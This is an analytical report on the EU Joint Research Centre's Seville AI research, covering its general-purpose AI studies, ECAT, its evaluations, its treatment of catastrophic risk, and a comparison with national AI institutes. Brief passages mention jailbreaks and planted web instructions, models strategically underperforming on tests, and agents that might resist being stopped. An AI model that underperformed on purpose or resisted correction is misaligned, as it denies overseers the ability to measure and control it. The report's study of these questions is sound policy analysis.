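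Before it proposed the directive, the European Commission had said in its 2021 assessment for the AI Act that it would consider reversing or easing the burden of proof when it revised the rules on defective products. The JRC's paper may have improved the argument for the directive, but it did not put the subject on the agenda. The directive never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

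### What became of the six studies

The expert pool that the JRC ran from September 2024 to June 2025 had a better chance of affecting decisions, because it worked on questions the AI Office had to answer before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued its guidelines on 18 July 2025. The six studies came out only in October, as MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported. But the AI Office worked closely with the pool and could have seen drafts, and the JRC says the work "informed" the guidelines.

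The guidelines can be compared with the published studies on three points.

*A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation* proposes to judge whether a model is general-purpose by testing its abilities in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Evaluators first rate how much of each ability a test question demands. They then find the level of difficulty at which the model begins to fail, and combine the results for the four areas into a judgement of how general it is. The Commission chose a much simpler rule. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can produce text, speech, images or video, with exceptions for models that can do only a narrow task. The Commission probably preferred this rule because developers can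 estimate the number of calculations before they have a finished model to test.

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to measure these capabilities directly. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique called principal components analysis can compress scores on many benchmarks into a few numbers. Regulators could use these numbers to pick out the most capable models. The guidelines kept the Act's threshold. Legislators had agreed on it before the expert pool existed, so the experts cannot have supplied the number.

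*When a modified model counts as a new one.* *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. A regulator can compare the model's answers or abilities before and after the change, or rely on indirect signs such as the amount of data and computing power used to change it. The Commission adopted an indirect sign, computing power. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible as the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

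In this last case, Seville's general-purpose AI work comes closest to matching an official rule, but only in method. The study's abstract does not include the one-third figure, and regulators had used computing power as a rough measure of AI models before the pool began. The Commission suggested a threshold of 10²² for general-purpose models when it consulted the public in April 2025, then raised it tenfold in July. It is unclear whether the experts, the respondents or the AI Office's staff prompted the change. If the experts did, it would be the strongest evidence of influence in the record.

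The studies may matter more in future. MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* suggests that their methods "could shape enforcement" of the rules. Computing power is an increasingly crude guide to what a model can do, so the AI Office may eventually need tests like those the experts proposed.

The pool also included people who already knew the JRC well. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, two of the four people who wrote the study on modified models, had written the 2020 report on AI readiness levels with Emilia Gómez of the JRC, who was one of the study's editors. They were well qualified, but the pool was not a fully independent check on the JRC's thinking.

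### ECAT and the cases against platforms

A fine or an order that depended on ECAT's tests could in principle provide the strongest evidence of influence, and the Commission has brought several major cases under the Digital Services Act since the centre opened. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* traces the case against TikTok, which the Commission opened in February 2024. TikTok settled the part on advertising with binding commitments in December 2025. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the app's addictive design broke the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in May that an investigation of Facebook and Instagram over similar concerns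 was still open, and that the shopping platform Shein was also under scrutiny.

There is no good public evidence of what ECAT contributed to any of these cases. The fine against X probably needed little of ECAT's specialist expertise, since it concerned matters such as misleading verification badges and researchers' access to data. The TikTok case is a better test of ECAT's contribution. The Commission has suggested that TikTok disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks at night and adapt its recommender system. To justify these changes, it has to show how the design affects users. TikTok calls the Commission's findings "categorically false". If the dispute reaches court, more of the technical evidence may become public.

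Published research from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) at least shows how its staff could help. *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025) presents a review by JRC researchers that sorts audits of platforms into four kinds. Some start from reports by users or journalists and uncover a new risk. Others change an algorithm's inputs and observe its outputs to work out how it makes decisions. A third kind examines how buttons, comments and layout affect behaviour, and a fourth measures how many users encounter a harm and how severe it is. A case about addictive design would probably need the last two. However, the review organises existing methods and does not record ECAT's own investigations.

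Outsiders have published little about ECAT's results or its independence. Its scientists work for the Commission, which both brings and decides the cases. This makes it easier to share confidential company data with them, but it also means that a platform, or a critic who thinks the Commission is too lenient, has to rely on the Commission's account of what the tests found.

### What the official evaluations found

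Outside experts have regularly evaluated the JRC and have mostly praised its usefulness to policy. None of these evaluations was designed to test whether a particular law would have been different without the JRC's work.

The Joint Research Centre (2008) published an evaluation of its work in 2002–2006 by a fifteen-member panel under David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. The panel visited every institute and read material that the JRC supplied. It judged the IPTS successful in policy support, with more requests than it could handle, but less successful in research, partly because it didn't publish all its results. The panel was "somewhat surprised" that the JRC as a whole mainly reacted to requests, and found it better at helping to carry out policies than at setting the agenda. This fits the later record on AI, where Seville's work is easier to connect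 with guidance and monitoring than with the drafting of the AI Act. The panel acknowledged that to judge the policy support in detail, it would have needed to study the JRC's products further and have more contact with its customers.

Later panels had the same difficulty. The Joint Research Centre (2016) acknowledged that the panel reviewing 2007–2013 "could rarely address individual research actions". Its *JRC Implementation Review 2017* praises the speed of the 2016 reorganisation, but that praise concerns management rather than influence.

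The most recent full evaluation to cover the AI work is *Interim evaluation of the activities of the Joint Research Centre* (Heuer, Florea and colleagues, 2023). The nine panel members received 60 case studies and interviewed three members of the JRC's governing board and eight officials from other EU bodies. They listed the AI Act and the Digital Services Act among the laws the JRC had supported, but did not specify what it had changed in either. ECAT had only just opened, and they wrote that it was "expected" to make the JRC more effective. Outside experts assessed the case studies, and the departments concerned commented on them. However, because the case studies were meant to illustrate the impact of selected activities, they cannot show how often the JRC's work has no impact.

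Heuer and colleagues were more critical of how the JRC chooses its work, finding it "unclear who sets priorities". They repeated an earlier panel's advice to adopt criteria for taking on and dropping subjects, and recommended that the JRC check its past foresight studies against what happened. They also found that, despite its policy role, the JRC was largely invisible to national administrations and, to some extent, to policymakers in the EU institutions.

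According to *Scientific excellence for EU policy*, from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), EU policy documents cited the centre's publications more than 5,400 times between 2020 and 2024, a higher rate relative to output than other organisations achieved. In the underlying assessment, Bello, Biagi and colleagues (2026) treat frequent citation as evidence of a critical role in shaping policy. But the total covers all of the JRC's work, from nuclear safety to farming, and Commission officials are likely to cite their own science service more often than an outside university. The JRC concedes that citations alone do not capture the value of its work, and says it therefore adds case studies. Citation counts can also overstate that value, since they give a "see also" footnote the same weight as a study that changed a rule.

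## What Seville studied, what it left out, and how national AI institutes differ

One criticism of Seville's choice of subjects is that its staff study technology mainly as a matter of markets, investment and jobs. Another is that they neglected catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or irreversible harm to society, for example through AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control over AI. Judging by Seville's publications, the first criticism is about half right, and the second is largely right for the years before 2024, when the AI Act gave the Joint Research Centre (JRC) a reason to take up severe risks.

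### Is the work mainly about economics?

The institute's mission encouraged an economic approach from the start by linking technology to employment and competitiveness. AI Watch continued this approach by counting AI companies, research papers and investment. The JRC's wider work on AI often starts with economics too. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* summarises a 2025 JRC report and starts with Europe's position in the market. The EU accounts for 7 per cent of the world's generative AI activity, compared with 60 per cent for China and 12 per cent for the United States.

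Tony Bunyan of Statewatch made this complaint about the institute itself when he wrote that its biometrics study put "economics and profit" above civil liberties. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, criticised the Commission, not Seville, for monitoring AI investment too weakly. In a May 2024 report on EU AI policy, the auditors described the investment targets as vague and unchanged since 2018, and found that the Commission had no adequate system for tracking results. Their criticism still weakens the case for techno-economic work, because estimates of spending are of limited use without clear targets to compare them with.

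The best early evidence against the charge is *Privacy, Identity and Security in Ambient Intelligence* (Friedewald, Vildjiounaite and colleagues, 2005), an article that Yves Punie of the institute co-wrote with researchers from Germany, Finland and Britain. The article examined more than 70 research projects and roadmaps, many of which contained scenarios. For each scenario, it identified the main character, the setting, the information exchanged and how much the system decided on the person's behalf. Almost all the scenarios assumed the technology would bring benefits, and only a minority mentioned threats. Most of the characters were healthy, well-off adults, and everyone could afford the equipment.

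Friedewald and colleagues grouped the dangers under surveillance, identity theft, malicious attacks and a "digital divide" between those who could use the technology and those who could not. In one of their examples, a bed that weighs an elderly person to detect illness can also record when its owner gets up and how many people are sleeping in it. They also warned that a hacker who got into someone's personal device might remotely start a fire or a gas leak in that person's home. They wanted designers to build privacy protection into the systems, because users could not be expected to control every flow of data. The article lists threats without estimating how likely they are, and it has little to do with markets.

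That criticism doesn't apply to HUMAINT's research either. *HUMAINT* (Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that combines behavioural studies with machine learning and statistics. AI Watch lists joint work with HUMAINT on algorithms in criminal justice, AI in medicine, facial analysis and children's interaction with robots. The researchers look for age and gender bias in data, algorithms and the research communities that produce them. One of their reports proposes policy directions on AI and children's rights.

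Even the *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission summarised in terms of market shares, has about 17 pages on economics and about 30 on effects on society, including children's rights, mental health, gender bias and the environment. More than 70 people across the JRC wrote it, so it is only partly the Seville institute's work.

The institute seems to have focused most on economics in commissioned work. The ambient intelligence article, by contrast, came out of SWAMI, an EU-funded research project on safeguards, and HUMAINT began in a centre that the JRC had set up for exploratory research. In both cases, the researchers were freer to choose a subject than if they had been answering a request from an industry department.

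### What the JRC wrote about extreme risks

No prominent critic is known to have blamed Seville in particular for neglecting catastrophic risk. Critics have usually directed that complaint at the Commission. The charge would also be unfair to the old institute, since hardly any government body studied catastrophic risk from AI before the IPTS name disappeared in 2016. It is fairer to look at what the JRC published afterwards, and two general reports on AI, from 2018 and 2025, give a good idea of its priorities.

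The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was edited in Ispra, but its contributors included Emilia Gómez and Songül Tolan of HUMAINT. It looks at AI from eight perspectives: ethics, law, education, economics, cybersecurity, energy, data and the resilience of society. None is devoted to catastrophic risk. Autonomous weapons come last in a list of possible abuses, after fake news and attacks on self-driving cars. A separate chapter on China discusses military uses of AI, mainly as part of Chinese industrial policy.

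The Joint Research Centre wrote that general AI "would involve the development of consciousness" and was many years away, citing a 2016 American government report for the view that it would take several decades. The definition was a mistake, because a system does not have to be conscious to do most kinds of intellectual work or to be dangerous. Tying general AI to consciousness made the subject look like science fiction. The timeline also looks too long in 2026, given what AI agents can already do.

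The contributors named AI safety as an emerging field of research and cited one of its best-known papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others. But they brought up both in a section on protecting AI from attackers, who might corrupt its training data or feed it misleading images. The paper is mostly about systems that do harm without any attacker, because their designers gave them the wrong goal or trained them in the wrong conditions.

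In 2018 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) was worried about a loss of European values. In its launch announcement, it contrasted "AI for profit" and "AI for control" with a European "AI for society", and warned that if Europe got AI wrong its values "may be confined to the dustbin of history". The ethics chapter accordingly covers privacy, discrimination, mass surveillance and the manipulation of voters. It suggests new rights to choose human contact over care by a robot and to refuse to be profiled or tracked. These are serious concerns, and events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal had made them urgent.

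By 2025 AI had become much more capable, and Abendroth Dias and colleagues wrote more about autonomy. They describe AI agents that act on their own initiative, correct their own mistakes and carry out long tasks. They also see "a trajectory toward generalised intelligence". But in their chapter on technological trends they treat autonomy mainly as a legal and employment problem. They ask who is responsible when an agent causes harm, who owns what it creates and what will happen to employees. They do not ask there whether people could stop an agent that resisted correction. Their concerns about generalised intelligence are infrastructure, interoperability and governance.

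The report's abstract lists misinformation, bias, disruption to work and loss of privacy as the main challenges. The report's cybersecurity section is more technical and clearly explains "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and hidden instructions planted in web pages. But the quality of the evidence varies. In the chapter on trends, the claims for a technology called "AI Stem Cell" are based on a press release from the company that sells it.

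### Can Seville blame its customers?

One defence of the gaps in Seville's research is that an in-house service studies what its departments ask it to study. This defence is strong for ECAT, which exists to help enforce a particular law, and for the expert pool on general-purpose AI, whose questions came from the AI Act. If no department asked about AI-assisted weapons, Seville's staff could hardly have set up a large programme on them.

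This explanation works less well for the general reports. The Joint Research Centre described its 2018 report as "independent research and analysis", and nobody outside the JRC dictated the eight perspectives. HUMAINT's founders also had unusual freedom. The old institute had a duty to signal problems before they reached the political agenda, which would have been a good reason to look at catastrophic risk when no department was asking about it. The JRC's researchers had read the relevant papers by 2018 but gave the subject only a few lines.

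The small Seville team's priorities were still defensible, because biased algorithms and online manipulation were already harming people in 2018, while AI that could help make a weapon was hypothetical. But the JRC as a whole is large and has long experience of nuclear safety, a field where experts routinely study accidents that have never happened. It could have assigned a few people to do the same for AI.

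### What changed after the AI Act

The change came about because the EU's legislators agreed in December 2023 on the AI Act's chapter about general-purpose models. According to the editors' note in Vanschoren, the JRC then began an internal study of that chapter with two outside experts. The study covered capabilities, generality, systemic risk and computing power, and concluded that more research was necessary. The pool of fifteen outside experts followed.

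Vanschoren deals most directly with catastrophic risk. The study starts from four dangers that a draft of the EU's code of practice required developers of the most powerful models to assess:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over autonomous models

Vanschoren considers tests of general capability insufficient for identifying models that pose such risks, because a model with mediocre general scores may still be good at one dangerous thing. The study therefore proposes using two triggers together to decide whether a model falls under the stricter rules. One is a high score on general capability tests, and the other is a bad result on safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model actually produces harmful answers or behaves in harmful ways.

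Safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren suggests running them in two tiers. Every model would first go through cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that passed a capability threshold, or that were meant for sensitive uses such as medicine, would then get detailed tests for weapons and cyberattacks. This saves money but partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger, because a model with mediocre general scores that was unusually good at chemistry would usually skip the test that could reveal that ability.

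Vanschoren rates the benchmarks for cybersecurity as fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. The main measure cited for loss of control is the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own, which shows how independently a model can work but not whether it would resist being stopped. A related study in the collection proposes updating capability tests every six months. According to the Joint Research Centre, the study also recommends measures against "strategically underperforming", since a company might prefer its model to score below the threshold. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the study, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

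Another study in the collection, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), treats the number of people who use a model as a source of risk in its own right. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view has little effect on any one user, but it may shift public opinion if many millions of people consult it. The model does not have to be advanced. Companies would report each month how many people had sent a model more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the figures from all the companies that offer the model and compare the total with a threshold, which the study leaves open.

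Röttger and colleagues write that wide use alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but that biased models are almost certainly causing harm already. They also acknowledge that a rule based on the number of users could draw attention away from the most capable models and strain the regulator's resources. Their study is closer to Seville's older interest in bias and manipulation than to the new work on weapons.

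Outside experts wrote both studies, but press coverage can easily miss this. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* attributes the proposal about user numbers to the JRC and describes the Commission's researchers as "expanding the conversation about what makes AI risky". The JRC deserves credit for commissioning the work, but its staff have published less on catastrophic risk than the collection's covers suggest.

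A paper in *Science* from February 2026 is a better guide to the thinking of the JRC's own researchers. Nine of its eleven authors work at the AI Office. The other two are David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez of the JRC, who also edited the expert studies. All eleven wrote in a personal capacity. They ask how much testing a regulator can fairly demand, and they answer with the three steps that EU law uses to judge whether a measure is proportionate. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) sets out the steps as they apply to AI:

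1. **Suitability.** The test has to provide enough information about a specific risk.
2. **Necessity.** No other test that provides comparable information should be less intrusive or less costly.
3. **Balancing.** The value of the information has to justify the burden.

If two tests are equally good at showing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator should choose the one that doesn't require access to the company's confidential systems. Choosing the less intrusive test is a practical way to defend a demand for testing in court. The third step is the hardest to apply to catastrophic risk, because a company can calculate what a test costs, but nobody can say precisely how much it is worth to learn about a disaster that has never happened. Regulators who are unsure may therefore ask for too little testing.

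### How national AI institutes differ

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, is the best-known state body that tests advanced AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The French government created INESIA in early 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The comparison also includes the AI Office because it is the regulator that Seville advises.

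| | Seville teams | AI Office | UK institute | US CAISI | France's INESIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise the Commission; examine platforms' algorithms | Supervise general-purpose AI models | Test advanced AI for serious risks and study safeguards | Test AI for security risks; support voluntary standards | Coordinate state bodies that evaluate AI |
| Legal powers over AI developers | None | Can demand information and access, and impose fines through the Commission | None | None | None |
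| Staff | 35 at ECAT (late 2024) | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI safety (2026) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | No reliable figure | Supplied by member bodies |
| Budget | Within the JRC's | Within the Commission's | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | None of its own |
| Access to unreleased models | None known | Less certain than for models on the market | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | None known |
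| Published tests of leading models | None known | None known | Many | Several, including of China's DeepSeek | Joint exercises with other countries |

A national AI institute can give its government a measurement of a dangerous ability within days of a model's announcement, as the British institute did with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 its staff reported that they had tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. They estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

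Seville has published nothing comparable, partly because testing powerful models in the EU is the AI Office's job. Seville's staff have studied how to choose and judge such tests, and Vanschoren lists Inspect, the British institute's software for running them, among several open frameworks. The AI Office has legal powers that the British institute and CAISI lack. The British institute depends on companies' goodwill to see a model before release, and neither it nor CAISI can force a developer to change anything.

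A separate question is whether the AI Office has enough people to use them. After revelations about the same Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. He did not ask about Seville. Pisonero Hernández reports the answer from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

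Virkkunen added that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. A unit of about 40 people has to cover every powerful model sold in the EU, so outside help with designing and interpreting tests could matter a lot. Seville's researchers can provide some of that help, but to do the work that the British institute does, they would need access to the models and more experience of testing them for dangerous abilities.
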